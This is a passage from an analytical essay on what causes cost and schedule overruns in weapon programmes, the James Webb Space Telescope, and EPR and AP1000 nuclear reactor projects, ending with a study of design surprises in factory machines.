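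A 2009 American law requires the Pentagon to find the root cause whenever a major weapon programme's unit cost passes a critical limit. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) reports that analysts published reviews of 14 programmes over the following five years, but could trace an immediate cause back to its root in only a few instances. They might establish that a schedule was unrealistic, for example, but not why the Pentagon had adopted it.

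McNicol, of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, tried to take the explanation further. The largest source of cost growth was an unrealistic initial budget. Analysts who stop there will usually call the cause cognitive. But programme managers have a reason to propose low figures, because their programmes compete for money. Unit costs grew by an average of 46% for programmes that began when money was tight between 1965 and 1986, against 18% for those that began when it was plentiful. In the next cycle, which ended in 2009, the figures were 37% and 2%. If the explanation stops at this competition, the cause will be called institutional. McNicol goes back one more step and blames the top levels of government for taking years to match the armed forces' missions to their funding.

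In *Report to Congress on Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses* (Bliss, 2015), the Pentagon's own root-cause office found a similar pattern, with average cost growth about three times as high for programmes that began under lean budgets. This is good evidence that low estimates are partly a response to incentives, since estimators are unlikely to become naturally more optimistic whenever money is short. But McNicol's statistical model, which also includes each programme's priority and changes in policy, explains only a quarter of the variation between programmes.

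Deadlines can also determine where an investigation stops. Analysts have 45 to 60 days for each review, according to *Digging Out the Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (Blickstein and Shelton, 2014). RAND (2011) investigated four programmes in a single 60-day period. In that time a team can find that a budget omitted something, but probably can't reconstruct the negotiations that produced the budget.

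### The choice of baseline

An analyst also has to choose which budget to measure an overrun against before dividing it among causes. The Nunn-McCurdy law, which sets the Pentagon's cost limits, compares a programme's unit cost with both its original budget and its current one. A breach is critical if the cost is at least 50% above the original budget or at least 25% above the current one.

Blickstein and Shelton report that in December 2009 the Air Force expected to pay an average of $374 million, excluding development, for each Wideband Global Satellite, a military communications satellite. That was 40% above the original budget of $268 million and 27% above the current budget of $294 million. The 27% overrun was the more serious breach in law because it passed its critical limit and the 40% overrun did not. With development included, the overruns were about 30% and 18%, respectively.

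The choice of baseline affects each cause's share as well as the total growth. Measuring from the current budget of $294 million leaves out whatever raised it from the original $268 million. If that first rise came from optimism, for instance, optimism would look less important than it would under the original baseline.

Total cost and unit cost can move in opposite directions. Cancian (2010) notes in *Cost Growth* that the price of each F-22 fighter doubled, but the whole programme cost less than planned because the Air Force bought 60% fewer aircraft. The Stryker armoured vehicle had a fairly stable price, but its total cost grew because the Army liked it and bought more. Whether the F-22 overran depends on which cost is measured, and an analyst would have to settle that before looking for causes.

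### Tallies of weapon programmes

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008) sorts the cost growth of 35 mature programmes into four categories: errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters, and miscellaneous causes. Government decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth. Changes in quantity contributed 22%, new requirements 13% and schedule changes 9%. Mistaken cost estimates contributed 10%, and financial and miscellaneous causes together less than 4%.

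Those figures add up to only about 58%, so they are probably percentages of the original budget rather than shares of the growth. On that reading, a programme budgeted at $100 million would have grown by an average of $22 million because of changes in quantity. A press report, *Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), instead reports the 22% as the share of all cases of runaway costs.

The press report also concluded that technical challenges rarely raise the cost of weapons. RAND's categories can't establish that, because they record what the government did rather than why. The Pentagon may buy fewer aircraft because a war has ended, because the estimate was too low, or because a radar failed in testing. All three would count as a decision about quantity, but the first cause is institutional, the second cognitive and the third physical.

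According to Cancian, IDA attributed only about a third of cost growth to decisions, half the share that RAND did. IDA left out quantity, which must account for part of the difference. In about half of the decisions IDA counted, the Pentagon paid more for a more capable weapon.

Changes in quantity also multiply the effect of other causes. Suppose development costs $1 billion and the Pentagon plans to buy 100 missiles, so each missile's share is $10 million. If development costs rise to $1.5 billion, the share rises to $15 million. If the Pentagon also halves the order, it rises to $30 million. Restoring the order alone would remove $15 million of the $20 million increase, or 75%, and preventing the development overrun alone would remove $10 million, or 50%.

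The unit cost of the Remote Minehunting System, a Navy programme, grew by 85%. *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (McNicol, 2012) attributes 35 percentage points of this to a cut in the order, 22 to the consequences of poor reliability, 14 to a poor initial estimate and 8 to slower production, and leaves 6 unclassified. The points add up exactly, so the analysts must have assigned any combined effects to one cause or another. In a review of a programme to destroy chemical weapons, IDA's analysts declined to divide up the growth, writing that it "cannot be easily apportioned" between the causes they had found.

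Reviewers disagree about whether a cut in quantity is a cause. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* calls it a direct cause of some breaches. Blickstein and Shelton found changes in quantity in all six programmes they compared, but concluded that these changes were typically a symptom of something else. The Pentagon's root-cause office counts a change in quantity as a cause only if the reason for it was outside the control of the people buying the weapon and other cost growth would not have caused a breach anyway. Bliss (2017), in *Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses*, reports that about half of the changes failed the first condition.

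The office used that rule to reach the following totals for about 20 programmes it reviewed between 2010 and 2016. A programme could have more than one root cause.

| Root cause | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Poor performance by government or contractor managers | 10 |
| Unrealistic estimate of cost or schedule | 6 |
| Change in quantity | 4 |
| Unanticipated design, manufacturing or technology problems | 3 |
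| Unrealistic performance expectations | 2 |
| Immature technology or excessive manufacturing risk | 2 |
| Inadequate or unstable funding | 0 |
| Other | 6 |

Quantity is the largest item in RAND's study but a minor one here. Physical causes also look minor, since at most five findings concern technology or manufacturing, and engineers might have foreseen some of those problems. But the table counts each finding once, whether the problem added $10 million or $10 billion, so it can't show how much of the cost came from each cause.

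The largest category, management performance, is also the hardest to interpret. Bliss says reviewers should always examine a problem in terms of management performance, and a reviewer who does so will often find that managers could have responded better. The office found management faults in systems engineering, contract incentives, and how organisations noticed and responded to trouble. A missed reliability problem is usually a cognitive cause, while a badly designed incentive is an institutional one, so the ten findings cover at least two of the three kinds of cause.

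The office never identified unstable funding as a cause, although McNicol later traced much of the growth to competition for funds. These findings are compatible because the office asked whether money ran short while a programme was under way, while McNicol asked why its first budget had been too low. The office would record a low first budget as an unrealistic estimate.

Blickstein and Shelton found far more causes, 50 in just six programmes. They assigned 21 to planning, 18 to changes in the economy and 11 to programme management. Their management category includes unforeseen design problems, which the Pentagon's office lists separately, and their economic category includes changes in quantity. Anyone who compared only the headings would find disagreements that are just differences in labelling.

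### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope was a first of its kind, with a folding mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court that had to open in space. Two review panels, eight years apart, explained why its cost had risen.

The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) blamed budgeting and programme management rather than technical performance, which it called commendable and often excellent. When NASA formally committed to a cost and launch date in July 2008, the project's budget left out problems that its staff had already identified. NASA's leaders thought they had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. The panel concluded that the chance had been zero and estimated the cost at about $6.5 billion.

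But the panel chose to begin its analysis of the causes in July 2008. It acknowledges in its foreword that between 2002 and 2008 the project struggled with several new technologies, which took longer and cost more than forecast. Engineers had overcome those difficulties by the time of the review. If the panel had measured from the first estimate, it would have had to include them, and technical causes would have had a larger share.

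The panel also described causes that multiplied each other's effects. NASA had set aside a reserve for unexpected problems, but most of it was for later years. In the 2009 financial year, the reserve was 17% of the project's budget, compared with 91% two years later. When a problem arose, managers freed money for it by postponing other work, which then typically cost two to three times as much.

Suppose a faulty part costs $10 million to fix, and to pay for it managers postpone a $10 million task that later costs $30 million. Preventing the fault would have saved $30 million, made up of the repair and the $20 million increase in the cost of the task. Having a reserve that year would have saved only the $20 million. The panel was right that better budgeting would have saved a great deal, but poor budgeting added so much cost only because the hardware or the plans kept going wrong.

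The second panel, chaired by the former NASA and aerospace executive Tom Young, reported in 2018, after tests revealed further problems. It named five causes: human error, hidden faults in the hardware, inexperience in areas such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the system's complexity. Technicians had cleaned propulsion valves with the wrong solvent, a wiring mistake had sent too much voltage through pressure sensors, and fasteners had come loose from the sunshield's covers during a noise test. The panel estimated that these errors cost about $600 million and a year and a half. The solvent and fasteners were cheap, so most of the money presumably went on repairs, repeated tests and employing a large team for longer.

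The 2010 panel found the hardware apparently in good order and blamed the budget, while Young's panel in 2018 put much of the blame on mistakes in handling the hardware. They could both be right, because they examined different periods. Young's panel could see errors made after 2010, as well as faults that tests had not yet exposed in 2010.

### Where careful coders would disagree

Some of these findings are easy to classify as cognitive, institutional or physical. The known problems missing from the telescope's 2008 budget are a cognitive cause of the overrun, because the project's staff had already listed them. The shortage of reserves in the early years is mainly institutional, because the panel attributed it to limits on NASA's annual spending, which even perfect foresight wouldn't have lifted.

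The loose fasteners are harder to classify. The cause is probably not physical, because although the problem appeared only in a test, an inspector with a wrench could presumably have found it. One coder might call the cause cognitive, since somebody installed or specified the fasteners incorrectly and could have known better. Another might call it institutional, since people always make some mistakes and there was no inspection to catch this one. The two coders disagree about how far back to trace the cause, and no further evidence about the fasteners would settle that.

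Blickstein and Shelton trace the Wideband Global Satellite's breach to changes in the commercial satellite market, which no longer supplied some of the parts it needed. As with the shortage of engineers at Darlington, how the cause is classified depends on the outcome in question. The loss of suppliers is an institutional cause of the excess cost, but if someone could have foreseen that loss, the programme's assumption that the market would keep supporting it is a cognitive cause of the overrun.

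A single disputed item can decide the result. When the F-35 fighter passed its cost limit, its unit cost was 57% above the original baseline. McNicol's 2012 breakdown of IDA's figures attributes 14 percentage points to wrong assumptions about rising prices, 6 to an underestimate of the aircraft's weight, and 26 to a redesign after the aircraft proved too heavy. Smaller items make up the other 11.

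The first two items are cognitive. The redesign could be cognitive too, because aircraft usually gain weight during development and the planners allowed too little for it. But the programme was also trying to build three versions of one aircraft, including one that could land vertically, with as many shared parts as possible. A coder might therefore conclude that nobody could have known the final weight without building and testing parts of the aircraft, which would make the cause physical. The government also changed some design requirements, which would make part of the cause institutional. RAND and IDA both investigated, and neither could firmly assign responsibility for the redesign.

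Cognitive causes account for at least 46 of the 57 points, or 81%, if all of the redesign is counted as cognitive, but the two undisputed items account for only 35% if none of it is. Two coders could therefore agree on every dollar in the F-35's accounts and still disagree about whether avoidable ignorance caused most of the cost growth.

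## What happens when one design is built in several countries

When several countries build the same reactor, the steel, water and fuel behave the same way at every site, but the regulators, lenders, suppliers and crews differ. Cost differences between sites therefore point to local conditions, while a fault that recurs at every site points to the design or to physics. Comparing sites this way avoids some of the disputes about how far back to trace a cause.

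Neither inference is reliable by itself. Local conditions include local mistakes, so a cost gap may have a cognitive cause as well as an institutional one. A recurring fault may come from the vendor's habits, such as selling reactors before finishing their design.

Two recent reactor designs allow the comparison. Framatome of France and Siemens of Germany designed the EPR, a pressurised water reactor of about 1,650 megawatts with sites in Finland, France, China and Britain. Westinghouse's AP1000, of about 1,100 megawatts, runs in China and the United States.

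### Planned and actual results

*Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (Heikkilä, 2025) compares the plans and results of most of these projects, largely using figures the NEA published in 2020. The table gives costs in dollars per kilowatt of capacity, with updated construction times.

| Project | Construction began | Planned time | Actual time | First estimate | Later cost |
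|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EPR** | | | | | |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 5 years | 18 years | $2,020 | over $5,720 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 5 years | 17 years | $1,890 | $8,620 |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China | 2009 | 4.5 years | 9 years | $1,960 | $3,220 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | 2018 | 7 years | 11–13 years expected | $8,800 | $17,300 expected |
| **AP1000** | | | | | |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | 2009 | 5 years | 9 years | $2,040 | $3,150 |
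| Haiyang 1 and 2, China | 2009 | about 5 years | 9 years | – | – |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013 | 4 years | 10 years | $4,300 | $8,600 |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, United States | 2013 | about 4 years | abandoned in 2017 | $4,400 | about $9 billion spent |

Comparisons between rows are rough because the price years differ and it is often unclear whether public figures include interest. The Hinkley figures are in 2024 prices and use an estimate from that year. In constant prices, Hinkley's estimated cost rose by about 97%. Newspapers often compare the original £18 billion with the later £46 billion, which gives a rise of 156%, but the £18 billion is in 2015 prices.

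Vogtle needs a similar correction. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) gives a first forecast of roughly $10 billion and a final cost of about $21 billion, both without financing. It also lists estimates for three other planned pairs of AP1000s, which come to between $11.1 billion and $11.6 billion each when adjusted to opening dates in 2021 and 2022. Vogtle cost about 85% more than those estimates. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, paid the owners $3.6 billion to settle its guarantee. If that payment counts as part of the cost, Vogtle cost more than twice as much as estimated.

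Even the Chinese projects took about twice as long as planned, so any savings from China's institutions were not enough to make either design quick to build the first time.

A third design, the South Korean APR1400, shows a similar spread in cost. According to Heikkilä, it cost about $2,400 per kilowatt at Shin Kori in South Korea and $5,700 at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, although Korean companies led both projects. The companies have refused to release their financial records for Barakah, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference is profit.

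### What went wrong at Vogtle

William Jacobs, a nuclear engineer, monitored Vogtle for Georgia's utility regulator. Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy published a study of his testimony in November 2026. According to nuclear-news' summary of the study, *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026), Jacobs named three main sources of delay: an unrealistic and incomplete schedule, failures to meet the nuclear regulator's quality rules, and a design that was unfinished at the start and kept changing.

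The AP1000's designers wanted factories to build large modules of the plant because they expected factory work to be quicker and more consistent. The contractors chose a new factory at Lake Charles, Louisiana, that had never made nuclear-grade equipment, and its poor-quality work caused lasting trouble. The factory's inexperience was an institutional cause of the overrun, and the contractors' failure to allow for it was a cognitive cause.

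EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe de Columbia analiza las dificultades que retrasaron la ampliación* (2026) reports that the design went through more than 12,000 changes during construction. The Center on Global Energy Policy also cites the engineering firm Bechtel's review of V.C. Summer, which found that parts of the AP1000 design were still incomplete in September 2015, two and a half years after construction began there. Some changes came from the regulator, which set new requirements in 2009 for the shield building, the outer structure around the containment.

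Jacobs was already questioning the first opening date, April 2016, when the project was only several months behind, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Issues seen for new nuclear plant*. The contractor did not always give him the information he needed, and ENR's *Plant Vogtle Construction* notes that he had to judge progress without critical schedule data.

The Vogtle Monitoring Group, a second team of outside engineers, arrived in April 2018, a year after Westinghouse's bankruptcy. The owners' new construction manager, Southern Nuclear, was promising to open the two reactors in November 2021 and November 2022. After about three months with limited data, the group concluded that March 2023 and March 2024 were more likely. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024. Much of the delay against the 2018 schedule was therefore foreseeable, which makes its cause cognitive. The group also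 considered a cost of $17.1 billion achievable in 2018, which was about $4 billion too low, and it has since blamed almost all of that difference on mismanagement.

It describes the mismanagement in detail, though. Trying to meet impossible deadlines, managers started testing equipment before crews had finished the surrounding work. Electricians would pull one cable to the part due to be tested next, then damage it when they came back to pull the rest. Managers also counted work as complete before inspectors had seen it. Inspectors later found many breaches of IEEE-384, a standard that requires engineers to separate backup safety circuits so that one fire or falling object cannot disable them all. In March 2022 more than 25,000 electrical inspection reports were still incomplete.

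At the third reactor, fuel loading began 18 months after the start of hot functional testing, in which crews heat the plant without fuel. The American norm is six months. From January 2021 to January 2022, the project spent roughly $2.4 billion, yet the estimated cost of finishing it stayed at $2.7 billion. Trying to meet an unrealistic deadline caused so much of the rework that a realistic schedule might have made the plant cheaper.

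The Vogtle Monitoring Group attributes $1.72 billion of the $4 billion overrun to delay and $2.3 billion to inefficient work. The first figure covers the whole delay after 2018. Keeping the site open cost about $100 million a month for the 16 months when both reactors were late, and $30 million a month for the four months when only one was. The group derives the second figure from a single 13-month period, in which the forecast total cost rose by $2.8 billion. From that rise it subtracts about $0.5 billion for the delays forecast by the end of the period, using the same monthly rates. The two figures add up to the overrun partly by luck, since they cover different periods. They also include some effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the owner estimated had delayed the work by up to four months.

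The loss of shared orders was an institutional cause of higher costs, which better management could not have removed. Early estimates assumed that seven American sites would build 14 AP1000s and share the expense of engineering and the module factory, but by mid-2017 only Vogtle was left.

### What went wrong at Flamanville

Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, investigated Flamanville for its owner, the French utility EDF. In his October 2019 report, he called the original estimates of €3.3 billion and 54 months unrealistic. He also blamed insufficient design work before construction, unclear project management, strained relations with suppliers, and a loss of skills, particularly in welding. He considered the reactor's basic design sound, citing the two working EPRs at Taishan as evidence.

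France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found in its 2020 report on the EPR that the construction cost had grown by a factor of 3.3, to €12.4 billion in 2015 prices, and that interest and other expenses would bring the total to about €19.1 billion.

The steam pipes show how several of Folz's causes combined. EDF had decided to make the pipe welds so strong that engineers would not need to plan for a break, but it did not properly pass this requirement on to its contractors. In 2019 the French regulator ordered EDF to redo eight welds where the pipes pass through the containment wall. EDF then added €1.5 billion to its cost estimate and postponed fuel loading by about three years. EDF had set the stricter standard itself, so the problem involved no new physics.

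Taishan's success only partly supports Folz's view of the design. EDF owned 30% of the Chinese project, which started two years after Flamanville and four after Olkiluoto, so its builders could avoid earlier mistakes and had far more solutions to copy than Flamanville's builders did.

### Faults that travelled with the design

The clearest fault in the AP1000 was in the pumps that push water through the reactor core. Each pump and its motor sit in one sealed casing, so there is no shaft seal that could leak, but no commercial reactor had used sealed pumps of that size. In 2013, after factory tests, the manufacturer found that part of an impeller blade had broken off. It recalled pumps it had already sent to China, and further tests led to more changes. Sanmen's first reactor did not receive its corrected pumps until the end of 2015, about two years after planners had expected it to start.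 The reactor opened in September 2018, so the pumps account for at most part of its delay.

The manufacturer found the fault on a test stand, before any plant ran with the pumps. More analysis might have revealed weaknesses in the casting or the bearings, but only a long test could show that the whole machine would last. Earlier testing would have saved more time than better calculation. Even the long tests missed some faults. One of Sanmen 2's pumps failed in early 2019, which kept the reactor offline for most of the year. In October 2023 a motor fault in one of Vogtle 4's pumps helped delay the reactor's opening until 2024.

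During hot tests at Olkiluoto in 2018, the EPR's surge line vibrated more than expected. This pipe links the reactor's main circuit to the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the water from boiling. Engineers met the same problem at other EPRs and fitted dampers to absorb the movement. The vibration cannot account for the whole three years before Olkiluoto's owner loaded fuel in 2021, because other unfinished work filled much of that time. The cause was at least partly physical, since engineers can calculate how a pipe responds to a given force but find it harder to predict the force from turbulent water.

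Vibration can come from faulty installation as well as from the design. In January 2023, shortly before Vogtle 3 was due to open, its operators found a cooling-system pipe shaking during start-up tests, and bracing it delayed the reactor by about a month. Four reactors of the same design, the AP1000, had by then been running in China for about four years. The cause at Vogtle may have been the way the crew installed the pipe or its supports, rather than the shared design.

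Taishan's fuel damage appeared only after the plant had opened. Operators shut down the first reactor in July 2021 because radioactive gas was leaking from some of its fuel rods, and did not restart it for more than a year. Chinese officials put the number of damaged rods at about five out of more than 60,000. French safety authorities linked the damage to wear. They said flowing water had shaken fuel assemblies near the edge of the core, and small springs that hold the rods in place had broken. EDF had seen similar wear in older French reactors, but engineers could hardly have known which springs would fail in the new core without running it. EDF chose a stronger version of the springs for Flamanville. The fault did not delay Taishan's construction, but the owners lost more than a year of output from one reactor.

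Other late faults affected only one site. In October 2022 Olkiluoto's operators found cracks in the impellers of all four feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators. The cracks delayed regular production by about four months. Taishan has a different turbine plant, with different pumps, and had no such delay.

High failure rates in testing are weak evidence of unknown physics. The Vogtle Monitoring Group reports that over 60% of component tests failed, and suggests that parts had deteriorated after years of poor storage. In testimony reported in ENR's *Vogtle Monitors*, the monitors also said that unauthorised test methods had damaged equipment. The design did cause a deeper problem. Engineers had originally sized the AP1000's main buildings for a 600-megawatt reactor. Fitting a plant with almost twice the output into them left less room for cables, which the engineers could have seen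 on the drawings.

Every project ran at least four years behind schedule, and none of the known physical faults seems large enough to explain that. Problems from the unfinished design also carried over from site to site, and they probably caused more delay than the pumps did.

### Wages, safety rules and undisclosed costs

Lower wages and prices in China could explain nearly all of the cost gap with the West. Heikkilä modelled the same EPR at Taishan and Hinkley and estimated that, excluding interest, it would cost $2,300 per kilowatt at Taishan and $7,300 at Hinkley. Before she adjusted for Chinese wages and prices, the Taishan estimate was $6,900. By these estimates, cheaper labour and materials account for $4,600 of the $5,000 gap, or 92%.

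That adjustment is uncertain. Heikkilä set Chinese construction wages at 18% of American ones, the top of a range that starts at 5%, and reduced material prices by 25%. Her model also does not establish how smoothly work goes in China. She assumed that supplier delays at Taishan, and losses from design changes in its buildings and reactor equipment, would average zero, and the shorter schedule in the model largely results from those assumptions. With the risk of delay included, the estimates rise to $3,000 and $11,500.

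The remaining $400 per kilowatt reflects differences in what has to be built at the two sites. Hinkley has a taller outer containment and a second, analogue control system, which British rules require as a backup to the digital one. Its five largest extra items add about $570 million in direct costs, against a modelled total of $24 billion for the plant. These figures probably understate the effect of British requirements, because EDF has counted about 7,000 design changes and Heikkilä could include only a few of them. The model's Hinkley estimate is also a third below EDF's own.

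A safety feature with a low direct cost can still cause an expensive delay. Another of Heikkilä's comparisons concerns the APR1000, a smaller relative of the Korean APR1400. Its designers adapted it to European rules, partly by adding a core catcher, a structure under the reactor that would hold molten fuel after a severe accident. The core catcher adds only $71 million in direct costs, but crews must build it before they can continue with the containment above. In the model, building it takes ten months if all goes well and 20 months in a typical case.

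China and the United States also built different versions of the AP1000. China's earlier version has a conventional reinforced-concrete shield building, while the American version has the steel-and-concrete one that the 2009 requirements led to. Part of the cost difference between Sanmen and Vogtle therefore comes from the shield building, and some of that extra money paid for more protection against an aircraft crash.

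Exchange rates also distort the comparison, because they reflect trade and finance more than the cost of hiring a welder. Chinese state companies publish little about how they account for subsidised loans, land or work by sister companies. If Taishan cost more than reported, the gap that institutions could explain is smaller.

### Second units on the same site

Comparing two reactors on one site keeps the country, the owner and most suppliers the same. Dates from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database suggest that the second reactor was not built much faster than the first. It should have been if being first were expensive mainly because the crew had never done the work.

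| Site | First unit, start of construction to commercial operation | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanmen | 113 months | 107 months |
| Haiyang | 109 months | 103 months |
| Taishan | 109 months | 113 months |
| Vogtle | 124 months | 125 months |

The second unit was built six months faster than the first at each of the AP1000 sites in China, but no faster at Taishan or Vogtle. The builders had little to learn from because they started the second unit only five to nine months after the first. Both units waited for the same pumps, drawings or inspectors. Managers also moved workers to the first unit when it fell behind, which slowed the second.

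Learning is clearer in the last stages. According to the Vogtle Monitoring Group, Southern Nuclear corrected many of its bad practices on the fourth reactor. For example, engineers now needed permission from senior managers to test a part before its surroundings were complete. The period from hot testing to fuel loading fell from 18 months to about five. The crews had also learned by then how to meet the cable-separation standard, which was a matter of training rather than physics.

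Construction of Hinkley's second reactor started a year after the first, and EDF says the same tasks are taking 20% to 30% less time on the second. The figure is EDF's own, and neither reactor has reached the testing stage that caused so much trouble at Vogtle.

A longer gap between projects should allow more learning. In Heikkilä's model, a Hinkley-type plant costs 40% less by the tenth repetition, or 57% less with the risk of delay included. Most of the saving is in indirect costs such as supervision. These figures are based on American data from the 1980s and assumed rates of learning, but American builders' costs in that period rose with repetition.

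Britain's next plant, Sizewell C, will be a better test because it copies Hinkley's design. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) gives an expected cost of £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. If those prices are comparable with Hinkley's £46 billion, the government expects Sizewell C to cost between 12% less and 4% more. The site and financing are different, but the planners do not seem to expect a finished design to halve the cost. In the United States, the regulator has built lessons from Vogtle into its renewed approval of the AP1000 (POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026)), so the next American owner can at least start from a complete design.

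### How large the institutional part could be

Construction time is a better measure than cost for comparing countries because it does not depend on wages or exchange rates. Flamanville took 204 months to reach the grid, 144 more than planned. Taishan's first unit, in China, took 109 months. The 95-month difference is about two-thirds of Flamanville's overrun. Vogtle 3 overran by 76 months but took only 11 to 15 months longer than the first units at Sanmen and Haiyang, a difference of between a seventh and a fifth of its overrun.

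The order of construction probably biases these two results in opposite directions. Flamanville came before Taishan and had to solve problems that the Chinese builders could then avoid, so two-thirds is probably too high. Vogtle came after the Chinese AP1000s and could have learned from them, so a seventh is probably too low.

The answer for cost depends on how much we raise the Chinese figures to allow for cheaper labour and materials. Heikkilä's model implies tripling them.

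| Chinese cost multiplied by | Part of Flamanville's cost above Taishan's | Part of Vogtle's cost above Sanmen's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | none | none |

Multiplying by one is clearly wrong, since Chinese workers earned far less. Multiplying by three may be too much if Chinese sites used more hours of cheap labour for the same job, because a Western builder would have replaced some of those workers with machines. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute between none and about a quarter of the final cost to local causes, along with a seventh to two-thirds of the delay.

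These ranges measure the effect of institutions only under two more assumptions. One is that local mistakes were minor, which is doubtful at Vogtle, where the false schedule did so much damage. The other is that China's own institutions added no cost or delay. If contracts and political deadlines led builders in every country to start before the design was finished, institutions caused more of the extra cost and delay than any comparison between countries can show.

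## Whether the missing facts could have been known in advance

Better thinking can prevent a fault only if the designers have the facts that would reveal it, or can get them before they build. Comparing sites can show that a fault came from the design, as the AP1000's broken pump blade did, but not whether anyone could have predicted it. Finding that out requires identifying, for each fault, which fact would have prevented it and who knew that fact during the design.

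*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) did this for two new machines that helped attach large chips to circuit boards. Factories attach these chips with solder paste, which melts in an oven and hardens as it cools. The profiler scanned each board with a laser to check the position, amount and shape of every dot of paste. The placer, a robot arm with a camera, set each chip down so that its metal legs rested on the dots. One computer manufacturer developed both machines for its own factories, but different teams designed them and different factories used them first.

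### Twenty-two surprises

By the time of the study, the first profiler had been running for 18 months and the first placer for two years. The researchers looked for problems that appeared after installation, seemed serious enough to repair and had a known cause. They found 27. Users or designers had known about five of these in advance but had not solved them. For example, the placer's specification required it to handle every board without extra set-up. The designers could not manage this in time, so both sides agreed to postpone it.

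The other 22 problems surprised everyone. For each one, the researchers used the diagnosis to identify the information that would have let the designers avoid it, and asked where that information was during the design.

| The missing fact during the design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hand: the designers knew it but did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Unasked for: it existed in the factory, but the designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
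| Not yet existing: someone created it after installation | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **9** | **13** | **22** |

The placer's designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they didn't see its importance because they tested with adhesive tape in their laboratory. Using real solder there would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, chips slid sideways as the arm pressed them down. The dots of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a chip aside if its legs landed on the slopes instead of the tops.

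The placer's camera also had to find metal patterns on the surface of each board. It worked well on the sample boards the factory had supplied, which were green. In production it sometimes failed, and engineers who investigated found that the failures occurred on light yellow boards. The factory's staff knew that boards varied in color, but they did not know that the designers would care, and the designers had not thought to ask.

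Some months after the profiler arrived, engineers working on another part of the process slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film that forms the boards' top coating. They wanted to spread flux, a chemical that helps solder stick, more evenly. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal layers inside the board, and the machine sometimes registered those layers as the surface. Asking the factory during the design would not have revealed the change, because nobody had yet decided to make it.

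Most of the facts in this last group came from the machines' users, who changed their minds about what they wanted. Operators of the placer found that they often had to adjust the positions of chips, and that the quickest way was an obscure command several layers down in a menu, so they asked for a more convenient one. The study counts this as a problem, but it is closer to a request for an improvement than to a fault.

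### How many surprises better thinking could have prevented

Better reasoning alone might have prevented ten of the 22 surprises (45%), because in those cases the designers already had the relevant fact. Better reasoning combined with good questions might have prevented 15 (68%). Neither could have prevented the remaining seven (32%).

If the 22 problems were a random sample from a much larger set, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 47% to 84% for the 68% figure and about 27% to 65% for the 45% figure. The true uncertainty is greater, because the intervals are calculated as if the problems were independent, but all 22 come from two machines in one company. One team's habit of testing with substitute materials could account for several of them.

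The study also counts problems without weighting them by severity, so a badly placed menu command counts as much as a machine that stops. For *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) interviewed the main user and the main engineer of each machine, mostly after the events, and checked their answers against each other and against factory records. Users and engineers largely agreed. But both machines eventually succeeded, and the study left out any problem that nobody had yet diagnosed. Machines that failed outright might have had more obscure faults.

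Even the 45% may be too high. The designers knew that the factory used paste, but the study does not report whether they knew how firm a dot of it was. Without that figure, they could have worked out that a chip might slip, but they would have needed a cheap test with real paste to learn whether it would. The researchers also worked backwards from a known cause, which made the relevant fact easy to pick out, while the designers would have had to find it among thousands of others.

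However, a designer can sometimes avoid a fault without knowing the fact behind it. Von Hippel and Tyre point out that engineers can make a design less sensitive to its surroundings, for example by giving a bridge a safety margin. A camera that could pick out metal against any background would have worked on the yellow boards even if nobody had asked about color. A profiler that did not depend on the thickness of the film would have kept working after the later change. But this protection costs money, and designers cannot afford to protect against everything.

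Foreseeing a problem is also not enough to solve it, since five of the problems were known in advance and still were not solved. If those five are included, better reasoning and questions might have prevented 15 of 27 problems, or 56%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a reactor or a chemical plant. The study sorts facts by whether the designers or the factory had them, so it has no group for facts of nature that nobody had measured. Many such facts were missing for pioneer process plants, including heat and mass balances, and for the fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility. Von Hippel and Tyre mention the engineers who built the first supersonic aircraft without knowing all the stresses it would meet. Those engineers could rely on the stresses staying the same while they learned about them, whereas people in a factory can change the problem while the designer is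 solving it.

### Too many combinations to check

According to the 1995 study, the designers overlooked ten facts they already had because a machine and a factory have too many features that might interact. A circuit board has a color, size, weight, flexibility, chemical composition and resonant frequency, any of which might matter to some machine. Which ones matter depends on the design, and designers keep changing it. Color became relevant only when the designers chose to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only when they chose a model and lighting that could not distinguish metal from a yellow background.

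Suppose the machine has 100 relevant features and the factory another 100. There are 10,000 ways to pair a machine feature with a factory feature. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each pair would need almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. If a fault can depend on any combination of three of the 200 features, there are about 1.3 million combinations, and checking them would take the engineer more than a century. Every design change would mean repeating some of the work.

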